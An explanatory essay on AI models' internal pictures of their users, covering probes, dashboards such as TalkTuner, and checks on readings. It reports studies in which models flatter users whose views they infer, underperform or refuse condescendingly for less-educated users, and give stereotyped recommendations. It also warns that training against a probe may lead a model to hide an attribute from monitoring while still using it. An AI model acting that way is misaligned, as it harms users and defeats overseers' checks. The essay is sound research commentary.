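# Risks of showing users and training against a model's internal picture of them

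## What a model's picture of its user is and why people want to use it

Suppose a user mentions the Eiffel Tower to an AI assistant and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The assistant gives the rate against the euro, although nobody told it where the user lives. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit research lab Transluce, use this example to introduce their work in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They give two reasons to think the assistant's answer is based on an inference about the user. The assistant's answers are consistent with each other, since it will also reply "Paris" to a question about "the capital". The answers also change with the cue, so a user who mentions the Shibuya Crossing, in Tokyo, gets answers that assume Japan.

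The guess is sensible and will often help. But it is wrong for a Canadian just back from a week in Paris, who can find out about the guess only by noticing the odd currency.

Researchers call the set of such inferences the *user model*. The language model is the program that produces the text, and the user model is what that program has internally inferred about the person typing. Each item in it, such as age, gender, education or income, is an *attribute*. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses roughly this definition. Choi and colleagues are stricter and count a feature inside the network as part of the user model only if it correlates with the attribute and also has a causal effect on the answers. This excludes, for example, a trace of the user's age that never affects an answer and so cannot make one worse. They also separate the facts about a user from the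 *revealed belief*, which is the attribute value that the answers show the model assumes, such as French for the Canadian's nationality.

### Activations, probes and steering

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that uses numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. The network splits incoming text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of stages called *layers*, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running list is the *residual stream*. The numbers the network computes at each layer are its *activations*, which are new in every conversation.

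If the network has inferred something about the user, the inference has to sit somewhere in the activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to find it. They collect conversations whose users' attributes they know, run the language model over them, save the activations and fit the classifier to predict the attribute. The simplest and commonest kind is the linear probe:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

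Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of the same length that the researchers fit to their examples, and b is a single constant. The product w·h is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability, for instance that the user went to college. When z is 0, p is 0.5; when z is 2, p is about 0.88; and when z is −2, p is about 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space with as many dimensions as h has entries, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along that direction.

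Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained linear probes on the internal activations of Meta's open chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were more than 90% accurate, although *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the wording of similar conversations predicts these attributes almost as well without any language model. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later paper by much the same team, reports directions for the same four attributes in the activations of several open-weight chatbots, with evidence that these directions causally affect the chatbots' answers.

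*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. Usually this means adding a direction, so that h becomes h + N·v, where v is the direction and N sets the strength. The w that a probe uses for reading can also be used for steering. If v is w scaled to length one, the total inside the sigmoid goes up by N times the length of w. The probe's reading is therefore certain to change, but only an experiment can show whether the chatbot's answer changes too.

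*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples or towards a new goal. Unlike steering, it changes the model's weights.

### Why anyone would read or change it

Much tailoring is welcome. Most people would want a chatbot to explain things differently to a child, as a doctor does. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that tailoring is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. They also expect bad tailoring, because developers train chatbots on human ratings. A model with an accurate picture of its raters can earn high ratings by giving them better advice or by telling them what they like to hear.

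The second route leads to flattery, or *sycophancy*. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks and then gave their histories to several models. On requests for personal advice, the researchers checked whether a model would point out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Memory profiles, short user summaries like those commercial assistants keep, were associated with a 45% rise in over-agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. For political explanations, participants rated how far the text reflected their views. Those ratings rose only where the model could accurately infer the person's politics, and the rise was a modest 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. This ties flattery fairly directly to the user model, since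 a model can hardly lean towards views it has not inferred.

Newer models still show the effect, but its size varies widely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each of which invites agreement with a doubtful claim. Each message was matched to an invented user, and placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Both groups supplied the information about the user as text, so their results show how that information changes answers, but not where in the network the change happens.

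Models give some people worse answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. When the biography described someone with little formal education, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B all did significantly worse on questions about common misconceptions than with no biography. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was both less educated and a non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% with no biography. In one refusal, it said the question was "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village."

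These are old models, and the researchers concede that their machine-written biographies verge on caricature, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots. But *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found the same pattern when it put the same questions to Llama 3.3-70B under different user identities. The answers changed with the identity, while a probe for true and false answers found comparable knowledge inside the network in each case. If the network contains the right answer but some users do not get it, teaching the model more facts will not help them, but changing how it uses its guess about the user might.

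A model can treat users unequally without giving any of them a wrong answer. For *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Yan, Wu and Le wrote pairs of conversations that ended with the same request for five films and differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap". They tested nine kinds of cue, with 50 pairs for each, on five fairly small models. Depending on the model, between four and seven of the nine kinds significantly shifted the recommendations. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child did so in all five models, while cues suggesting a white user did so in none. The recommendations also tended to shift more when the model's activations differed more between the two conversations, with a correlation of up to 0.87. A user who gets a narrower list of films doesn't see the other lists, so they can't compare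 them.

Some inequality in how models serve users probably doesn't come from a user model. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models answer fewer questions correctly when the questions are in dialects such as Singaporean English or African American English. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that people who write with weaker organization or a narrower vocabulary get replies with the same weaknesses. The first could happen because the model saw little text in those dialects during training, and the second because it copies the style of the prompt, without the model inferring anything about the user in either case. Where these explanations hold, correcting the user model would not remove the harm.

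### The dashboard proposal

Two Harvard computer scientists, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, came up with the idea of showing users the model's picture of them on screen. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) recounts that it began when Viégas, a native speaker of Portuguese, asked ChatGPT in that language what to wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. Portuguese grammar usually forces a speaker to pick a gender for the person addressed, so the reply revealed a guess that would mostly have been hidden in English.

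Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, turned the episode into a general argument. They thought that chatbots should have instruments, as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. A Tesla's screen shows the surrounding traffic as the car's software interprets it, which helps the driver judge how far to trust the software. Tesla's engineers designed that picture of the road, but Viégas and Wattenberg conjectured that neural networks form comparable pictures without anyone designing them. They also conjectured that two of these, the network's model of the user and its model of itself, would matter in almost any application. The model of itself might register, for example, whether the network is writing fiction or fact. They remarked that a 53-year-old in London would want to know that the fashion advice they were getting was meant for a teenager in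 Cleveland. The need is greater with medical or legal advice. After seeing reports that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told someone "You have not been a good user," they also wanted a warning light for any sign that the system was judging the user negatively.

They did not expect the readings to be reliable, and argued that their unreliability was a reason to show them. A driver who sees the cars on a Tesla's screen jump between lanes learns that the software isn't tracking them reliably. A user who sees a display waver between "adult" and "child" would likewise learn that the chatbot needs clarification.

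They called all this "tentative and untested", as they had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. A working prototype, TalkTuner, followed in 2024. In *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) then considered control as well as monitoring, and suggested that dashboards that can steer the system might be especially important for keeping children safe.

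Viégas and Wattenberg's 2023 essay raised two dangers. A malicious user might watch the readout to find a harmful internal state faster, and a model might learn to fool the software that extracts the readout. They answered the first by saying that a speedometer also tempts drivers to see how fast the car will go, but is still worth having. That is a fair defence of displaying the model's internal state but a weaker defence of letting users control it, because a speedometer cannot make the car go faster. For the second danger, they suggested social norms, such as not telling a robot its own emotions, but these would do little where the developers themselves are training the model against the readout. Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had similar concerns. They worried that models might start hiding their biases under scrutiny and that malicious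 actors might use dashboards to do harm.

### Four acts and three worries

People who talk about "using" the user model can mean four different things: reading it, showing it, letting users change it, and training the model so that it no longer appears. A developer who reads the user model runs a probe and keeps the result. Showing it puts the same result on the user's screen. Neither act touches the weights or the activations, so the chatbot would have given the same reply to the same words with the display switched off. (The display may still alter the conversation, because a person who sees "child, 80%" is likely to write the next message differently.)

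Letting users change the picture is more invasive than showing it to them. The user sets an attribute, and the software steers the model's activations to match. This affects only the current run and leaves the model itself unchanged. Training is more invasive still, because it changes the weights and therefore affects every later conversation with every user, including those who never saw a dashboard. For example, a developer might fine-tune the model with a penalty whenever a probe can still detect the user's gender.

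Showing users this picture and training against it raise three concerns. The model may keep an attribute in a form that the probe cannot read and still use it in its answers. Bias may shift to a *proxy*, a feature such as occupation or favourite topic that correlates with the attribute. And people may manipulate the picture by claiming to be adults or experts to get answers they should not have.

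Much of this follows from Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s about monetary policy. In its popular form, it holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring well. The linear probe measures only one direction, w, so in LLaMa2Chat-13B the activations can change in the 5,119 dimensions at right angles to w without changing p. Before anyone trains against the probe, a low reading is decent evidence that the attribute is absent, because no training has pushed the information into directions the probe doesn't measure. Once training rewards low readings, the network can produce them by discarding the attribute or by storing it along another direction that later layers can still use, and the probe gives the same reading in both cases.

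An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues illustrates what optimizing for an imperfect measure can do. They trained a small Llama model on scores from an automated judge, whose grading rules were meant to capture values such as supportiveness and empathy. Some of the rules counted agreement with the user as a sign of the value. After 10 training steps, models whose judge rewarded the value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models whose judge rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points (39.88% against 36.93%). The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it. The rules were also flawed from the start, so this is only partly an example of a good measure failing once a model is optimized for it. But the gap widened with more training, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

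The law applies to people as well as networks. Hardly anyone has a reason to falsify the age a chatbot has inferred if nothing depends on it. But if "adult" gets fuller answers than "child" and users can choose between them, their choices will soon show which answers they want, whatever their age.

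## Checking that a reading shows the model's own picture

A probe produces a reading for any text, whether or not the model has inferred anything about the person who wrote it. Anyone who wants to show that reading to users or train against it first needs evidence that it comes from the model's own picture of the user and not just from the words of the conversation. The probes that Chen, Wu and colleagues built for their 2024 dashboard are a good test case because they scored very well and a later study rechecked them.

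### Training the probes

Few real chats come with a record of the user's age, education and income, so the team had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat role-play conversations in which the user had a known attribute. The conversations covered four age groups (from child to older adult), three levels of education, three levels of socioeconomic status, and two genders. Chen and colleagues explain in their follow-up that they initially included a non-binary category but dropped it because the generated conversations and the resulting probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. The released dataset has between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute.

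The team ran each conversation through LLaMa2Chat-13B and added the start of a sentence, "I think the [attribute] of this user is". The model predicts the next word, which should be the attribute, so the activations at that point are likely to contain anything it has inferred about that attribute. The team saved these activations at every layer and fitted a separate linear probe to each layer. For an attribute with more than two values, a linear probe has one direction per value. Accuracy on conversations kept out of training was 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education, 0.97 for socioeconomic status and 0.98 for age.

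Because the added sentence calls for a guess about the user, the probe may detect an inference that the network would not otherwise make while answering a question about holidays. The team also trained *control probes*, intended for steering, which read the activations at the end of the user's message with nothing added. These scored 0.91 to 0.96, only slightly below the probes that used the added sentence, so that sentence probably isn't what makes the attribute readable.

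### What the words give away

In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* compared these scores with those of a method that uses no language model. The method counts the words, word pairs and runs of two to four characters in each conversation, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and fits a simple classifier to these weighted counts. The classifier's accuracy is a *wording baseline*, a measure of how well the words alone predict an attribute.

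| Attribute | Chance | Words alone (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe falls within the baseline's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the baseline. The classifier reaches an accuracy of 0.91 to 0.98 from the user's messages alone, so the clues are in what the role-played user writes. Some of these clues have little to do with the attribute. When the classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. It had evidently learned, in part, how GPT-3.5 writes a woman or a teenager.

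This matters even for a probe that reads activations and never sees the text, because the network has to carry information about the words through its layers to write a reply. A probe can therefore learn to associate talk of homework with "child", just as the word counter does, even if nothing in the network connects the two. The probe, not the model, would then be making the inference about the user.

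*How High Is 0.6?* proposes a score that takes this into account:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score that simple inputs already achieve, which here is the wording baseline. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between the two is the *headroom*, and U is the share of it that the probe recovers. U is 0 when the probe does no better than the wording baseline and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. There is no way to estimate the ceiling for user attributes, so the paper sets it to 1.

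U is about a quarter for gender (roughly 0.02/0.08) and negative for education. Neither figure means much, because the headroom is so small. For age, where the floor is 0.98, a change of one percentage point in the probe's accuracy changes U by 0.5. The paper therefore relies on the direct comparison in the table.

The score is more useful when the wording reveals less about the answer. One well-known set of probes detects whether a statement is true. Some of these probes were trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. A word-count baseline trained on the number statements scores at chance on the translations (0.49), while the probes reach 0.97. This gives a U of 0.94, so the method doesn't explain away every probe.

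The paper concludes that the published accuracies can't show whether the model represents user attributes. That seems right, because a high wording baseline shows that the test was too easy, and a model with an excellent picture of its users would also have passed it. A harder test needs cues that a language model can use but a word counter can't. For example, a user might mention watching the first moon landing at school. A classifier can't use that phrase if it wasn't in its training examples, but a language model that has learned the date can infer the user's rough age.

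Chen and colleagues came closer to such a test in their follow-up. They applied probes trained on role-played conversations, without further training, to Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time. This is the best evidence that the probes learned more than how two chatbots play a role. It would be stronger with a wording baseline, since a word counter trained on the same conversations might also do fairly well on Reddit. Reddit comments also differ from chats with an assistant, where people may say much less about themselves.

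### Real conversations

Probe scores drop sharply on real chats. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two large collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own details. PRISM has 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. The other collection has 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States. The researchers trained probes at every layer of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They put all of a participant's conversations in either training or testing, so a probe could not score well by recognizing someone's style.

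The probes were scored by macro F1, which counts each group equally, so a probe that always guesses the largest group scores low. The best probes scored about 40 out of 100 with all groups included and about 70 when choosing between two equally sized groups. Probes generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, so the activations contain some information about the user. But their scores were far below the near-perfect ones on role-played chats.

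Asking a stronger model directly did not work much better. The researchers gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, with extended reasoning switched off, and asked it to pick the user's details from a list. It beat the baseline of always naming the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). On education it scored 33.0, against 59.7 for the baseline. Kimi chose "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

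*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) similarly found that models struggled to extract facts about users from 550 conversations collected from people. Human judges rated personalized replies no better than generic ones, while AI judges widely preferred the personalized replies. Synthetic users and automated judges can both make a system look better at knowing people than it is.

The drop has two possible explanations. Real people may reveal less about themselves than characters written to display an attribute, or role-played cues may produce a different pattern in the activations, so that a probe trained on them detects the wrong pattern. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) gives evidence for the second explanation. It compares probes trained on prompts with an added explicit or stereotypical cue to probes trained on beliefs the model had formed from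 natural conversation, testing each on both kinds of text. The cue-trained probes were almost perfect on new prompts of the same type but failed on the natural conversations. The probes trained on natural beliefs did substantially better across both kinds of text.

Neplenbroek and colleagues trained and tested their probes on real conversations from the same collection and still got low scores, so a mismatch between training and testing can't be the whole explanation. Real chats probably reveal less about the user than role-play does, and probes trained on role-play are at a further disadvantage when tested on real chats.

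The models may still have a picture of these users. All the scores in these real-chat tests compare a probe or a model with the truth about the user, so a model that was certain every user was a 25-year-old man would score badly despite having a definite picture of them.

### What the model assumes, true or not

The dashboard is supposed to show what the model assumes about the user, so a reading should be checked against the model's revealed belief, not the user's actual age or gender. When ChatGPT recommended a suit to Viégas, as if she were a man, a probe that read "female" would have given her gender correctly but misreported the model's assumption, so it would not have warned her.

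Choi and colleagues at Transluce developed a way to measure revealed beliefs by appending a question to a conversation whose answer depends on an attribute of the user. For example, if a model is asked where to renew a driving licence and names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. They generate several answers, and a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges which value of the attribute each answer assumes, with "none of the above" as an option. They shuffle the order of the options and average the judge's probabilities to get a probability for each value, such as 80% male.

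A question meant to reveal the model's belief about the user can instead create that belief. When the team asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was nearly always female, whoever the user was. This matters less with synthetic users, because the evidence about them is strong enough to override such a bias. But the cues in PRISM are faint, so the problem ruled out most questions there. The team found two questions that worked for gender in Llama-3.1-8B, a request for a Wikipedia biography box and a request for an obituary, and kept only conversations in which both gave the same gender. They found no suitable questions for the other attributes, or for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Their evidence about revealed beliefs in real chats is therefore limited to gender in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model.

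They read the activations with a *decoder* instead of a linear probe. The decoder is a copy of the language model, trained to take in activations from another run and answer questions about them in ordinary English, such as what gender the model has inferred for the user. They trained it on tens of thousands of synthetic examples in which hidden instructions described the user and the model's answer showed that it had used the description. The decoder received only the activations from the user's message, so it could not simply copy the instructions.

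On PRISM, the decoder agreed with the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It agreed with the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true genders did. This is an argument against the usual method of training probes on facts about users, since such a probe learns to predict those facts even where the model has them wrong.

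Asking the model directly may also work less well as models improve. For the 70B model, the decoder matched the user's true gender in 47% of conversations, while two ways of asking the model matched it in 26% and 6%. Gender is a sensitive guess to state openly, and better-trained models may be more likely to avoid the question.

The 73% is hard to interpret because models have default assumptions about users. If Llama assumed "male" in 70% of the conversations, a decoder that always answered "male" would agree with it 70% of the time. These defaults can be strong. In an informal 2026 replication of Chen, Wu and colleagues' work on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, the probes gave a 0.94 probability that the user was male when the message contained no hint of who had written it. "As a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, and "as a mum of three" lowered it only to about 0.5.

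At first sight the probe hardly reacts to "dad" and can't make up its mind about "mum". The sigmoid formula shows otherwise. A probability of 0.94 corresponds to a z of 2.75, 0.996 to 5.5 and 0.5 to 0, so the two phrases move the reading equally far in opposite directions from a lopsided starting point. A display that showed only "50% male" would hide a large shift. The same replication made 520 small edits to neutral messages and found that adding one emoji flipped the gender reading in 15% of the relevant cases, always from male to female. It is safer to judge a reading by how far it moves from the one for a neutral message than by its raw percentage. (Other readings in the replication were odder. "My wife and I" came out slightly less male than "my husband and I", but these are single phrases and the gap was only 0.02.)

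Relying on users' true attributes can also mislead researchers about what drives a model's answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked models for salary advice at the end of real conversations. With Gemma, the recommendations for two people who had discussed different topics differed by $1,678 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,681 if they did not. Because group membership made almost no difference, the researchers argue that inference about demographics is unlikely to be the main cause of differences in advice. That is persuasive for the groups they measured. But some of the strongest effects came from talk of luxury travel, which raised the recommended salary, and talk of tight budgets, which lowered it. A model that inferred the user's wealth would behave the same way, and neither collection of conversations recorded income. Only a measure of revealed belief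 could separate an inference about wealth from a direct effect of the topic.

### Readable but not used

Even if a reading matches the revealed belief on real conversations, the probe might not be reading the representation that produces the answers. For example, it could be reading a representation of the user's gender that has no effect on the reply, while a second, correlated one shapes the reply.

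Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a gap of this kind in a related setting, where models imitate survey respondents. The study gave Mistral-7B descriptions of 169 groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and compared the model with real answers from a large Pew Research Center panel of Americans. It first tested whether groups with similar opinions also have similar activations, and found that they do in some parts of the model. At a single *attention head*, one of the model's 1,024 components that move information between tokens, the distances between groups tracked the real differences of opinion for all six pairs of attributes in the study, though only weakly for race combined with religion. The best correlations anywhere in the network were about 0.63, after correction for picking the best location.

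This had little effect on the model's answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers towards the new group's real ones by less than 2% of the model's average error. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18–29 and 50–64 differed by 11 points, while the model's answers for the two groups differed by 1.7. Even that small movement was mostly uninformative, since the prediction for one group was typically no closer to that group's real answers than to another group's.

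Robbani then copied activations from a prompt about one group into a run about another, one layer at a time, to see where identity affects the output. The attributes with the best internal maps did not show the largest effects, which suggests that the best maps are not necessarily the ones the model uses. The clearest effect was for race combined with political ideology, which had one of the poorest maps. Age combined with party had one of the best maps, but no effect for it survived correction for the number of tests.

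A probe on the single head came 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. But averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question predicted each group's answer better than any probe did. The probe was good at predicting how people in general would answer a question, but close to useless at ranking the groups on it. Its lead over the model's own answers is therefore weak evidence that the model holds information about each group that its answers leave out.

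These results do not transfer directly to chatbots and their users. In the survey prompts, the identity belonged to an imaginary respondent, not the person typing. The copying experiments cover only Mistral-7B, and each changed a single layer, so the model may have used a second copy stored elsewhere. Plenty of evidence from chats also shows that cues about the user change answers, including the film recommendations in the experiments by Yan, Wu and Le. Robbani shows that being able to read an attribute from a model does not establish that the model uses it. A developer has to test that for each attribute and kind of request.

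To test whether a reading shows the model's own picture, researchers change the representation and see whether the model's answers change to match. Chen and colleagues got their causal evidence this way, though they call the analysis delicate because the cues are subtle and easily confounded. Even within one method, Choi and colleagues found that only one of two decoders that read attributes about equally well could be used to change the model's behaviour reliably.

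### Four checks before going further

The easiest check is a wording baseline, which predicts labels from word counts and needs no access to the model. It should be trained on the same conversations and labels as the probe. If the probe predicts revealed belief, the baseline must too, because a comparison on true gender would test something different. It also helps to test both on text from another source, where phrases memorized from one chatbot's role-play no longer work.

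The second check is to repeat the measurement on real conversations, with all of each person's chats in either the training set or the test set. Results should appear next to the score for always guessing the most common group and the reading for a neutral message. Accuracy will be modest for many attributes, so a display that often shows "unclear" would be less misleading than one that always names a group.

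The next step is to compare the reading with the model's revealed belief, using at least two differently worded questions. Asking the same questions without a preceding conversation shows which answers the wording alone produces. Where no neutral question exists, as Choi and colleagues found for most attributes on PRISM, there is not yet a good way to tell whether the reading shows the model's own picture.

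The last test is the causal one, and its importance depends on the developer's plan. A developer who only wants to show users what the model assumes could skip it, and could even use a word counter if it predicted the revealed belief well enough. But letting users change the picture, or training it away, requires finding the part of the network that affects the answers. Editing a trace that doesn't affect the answers would change the display but not the chatbot's behaviour.

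Each existing study passes only some of these checks. Chen and colleagues ran a causal test and got a good result on real Reddit comments, but they trained on true attributes, and the words alone account for most of their accuracy on role-played chats. Choi and colleagues obtained revealed beliefs from real conversations, for gender in one model, but ran their causal tests on synthetic text. They also compared their decoder with probes and direct questions, not with word counts.

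## Showing the picture to the user

Chen and colleagues built their probes into a working chatbot, TalkTuner, and watched 19 people use it. A dashboard to the left of the chat window lists the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with the probe's most likely value and a percentage. All four start at "unknown" because there is no conversation to read yet. In the full version, users can also fix an attribute at a value they choose and have the chatbot answer again.

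### The TalkTuner study

Each participant asked the chatbot for advice on what to wear to a friend's birthday party, an itinerary for a dream vacation, and a personal exercise plan. They did one task with the plain chat window, one with the dashboard added, and one with the dashboard and its controls. Chen and colleagues shuffled the tasks between the interfaces, asked people to think aloud, and interviewed them at the end. They measured accuracy by comparing the dashboard's readings with participants' self-reported age, gender and education. They did not ask about socioeconomic status, so the study can't show how often that reading was right.

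After six turns of conversation, the display was right 78% of the time, averaged over the three attributes. A display that showed "adult, college, female" to everyone would have averaged at least 82%, because all 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" band of 18 to 64, and 11 were women. The comparison is rough, since not everyone chatted for six turns, but it means the 78% is no evidence that the display could tell different kinds of people apart.

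The display was also less accurate for women. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women, though the researchers warn that the gap may not be statistically significant. Only six women had more than four turns, and the probes misclassified three of them. One asked for camping ideas and another mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and the display showed both as male. After a third wrote that she didn't own any dresses, the display showed her as a man with "some schooling". These errors are still informative because they look like stereotypes. According to Weaver, participants in the 2025 Harvard workshop also worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight.

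For some of these errors, the display may have accurately shown the chatbot's own mistaken belief about the user. Something like this happened when the display showed a male participant as female and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The researchers saw several such cases, in which a reading was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's answers. They did not systematically measure the beliefs its answers revealed, so the proportion of errors that were of this kind is unknown.

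People liked the dashboard anyway. Their wish to see it in future averaged 6.11 on a seven-point scale, and they were significantly more willing to use the full version than the plain chatbot. They filled in questionnaires only after using those two versions, so the ratings don't show how much of the appeal came from seeing the picture and how much from changing it.

Five participants said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven had privacy concerns, some about targeted advertising. The discomfort was worst when an inference was wrong. One woman said she was a little offended "by how it feels to not be understood." Another participant thought a poor person might dislike having to set their own status to "low". But participants who were uncomfortable with the inferences did not necessarily object to the display. One participant said that if the chatbot was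 going to have a picture of her anyway, she would rather see and adjust it "than having it be invisible".

Most of the 19 participants were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. They may have found the percentages easier to interpret, and the experience more fun, than other people would. The study included no children or people without degrees, who are among the users a wrong guess could harm most.

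### Trust

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to how accurately the dashboard described them. One said a correct reading showed that the chatbot "had a correct opinion on me and what I'm looking for".

Trusting a chatbot's answers because its picture of the user is accurate is natural but unsafe. A chatbot can correctly identify its user as a 30-year-old woman and still give her a bad exercise plan. She can see at a glance that it has her age and sex right, but judging the plan takes expertise, so she may check only the first. An accurate picture can even make answers worse, as with the political flattery that Jain and colleagues found. A dashboard would then show a correct picture next to a slanted answer. The TalkTuner questionnaire asked whether people trusted the chatbot's information, but the study did not score that information, so it can't show whether their trust was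 deserved.

The dashboard also lowered users' trust when it exposed stereotyped answers, including for some women who found they got better answers when the model treated them as "male". Lower trust is the more useful reaction because it is based on the answers themselves.

A larger experiment suggests treating enthusiastic ratings with caution. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. About half, chosen at random, saw a chart of the traits their instructions would produce, such as empathy and sycophancy. Like TalkTuner's readings, the chart came from activations, but it described the chatbot rather than the user. Those who saw it rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting it again. But they revised their instructions no more often than the control group, ended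 up with similar chatbots, and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

Participants who saw the chart reported more trust after chatting than the comparison group, 5.60 against 5.13. The researchers conclude that the chart increased trust, but their evidence is weak. The rise in trust during the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in trust after the chat (p = 0.042) was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, and with that many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. If the effect is real, it is worrying, because trust went up without any sign that people understood the chatbot better.

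TalkTuner's participants apparently used the plain version first, so some of their greater willingness to use the dashboard may reflect growing familiarity. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had a profile from a survey, and some had neither. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close people found the chatbot more than personalization did.

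### How people react to an inferred profile

A profile drawn from months of real use is more personal than the four broad attributes TalkTuner showed after a few minutes of chat. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) gave 18 regular ChatGPT users a tool that read up to 100 of their recent conversations and listed what a language model could infer from them. Each person rated about 12 inferences. They chose half themselves, and the tool added others it had scored as most sensitive.

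Curiosity was more common than distress, and average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, which scored 1.74 for comfort, than with intrusive ones that didn't, which scored 3.17. When one woman saw the suggestion that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected anyone to be able to work it out from her chats.

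Participants rated 166 of the 215 inferences as accurate, but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. Some other inferences were wrong because the tool mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user. One user pasted in a job description, and the tool took a detail from it to be true of that user. When another brainstormed for a class, it inferred an interest in acting. A probe could make the same mistake with a parent who asks for help with a child's homework.

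Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. The table gives average ratings out of 5 from Monteiro and colleagues.

| Who uses it | All inferences | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Other companies' tools that act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

The sample was small, fairly young and familiar with AI. The tool was separate from ChatGPT, so its list shows what a model could infer, not what ChatGPT had inferred or used.

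A profile may also change the person who reads it. Summers, Smith and Reczek (*An Audience of One*, 2016) studied adverts that companies target at people based on their searches and shopping. When people realized that an advertiser had inferred something about them, they treated the advert as a label and adjusted their view of themselves to fit it. In one experiment, people who received a targeted advert for an environmentally friendly product became more likely to donate to an environmental cause (Ohio State University, *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*).

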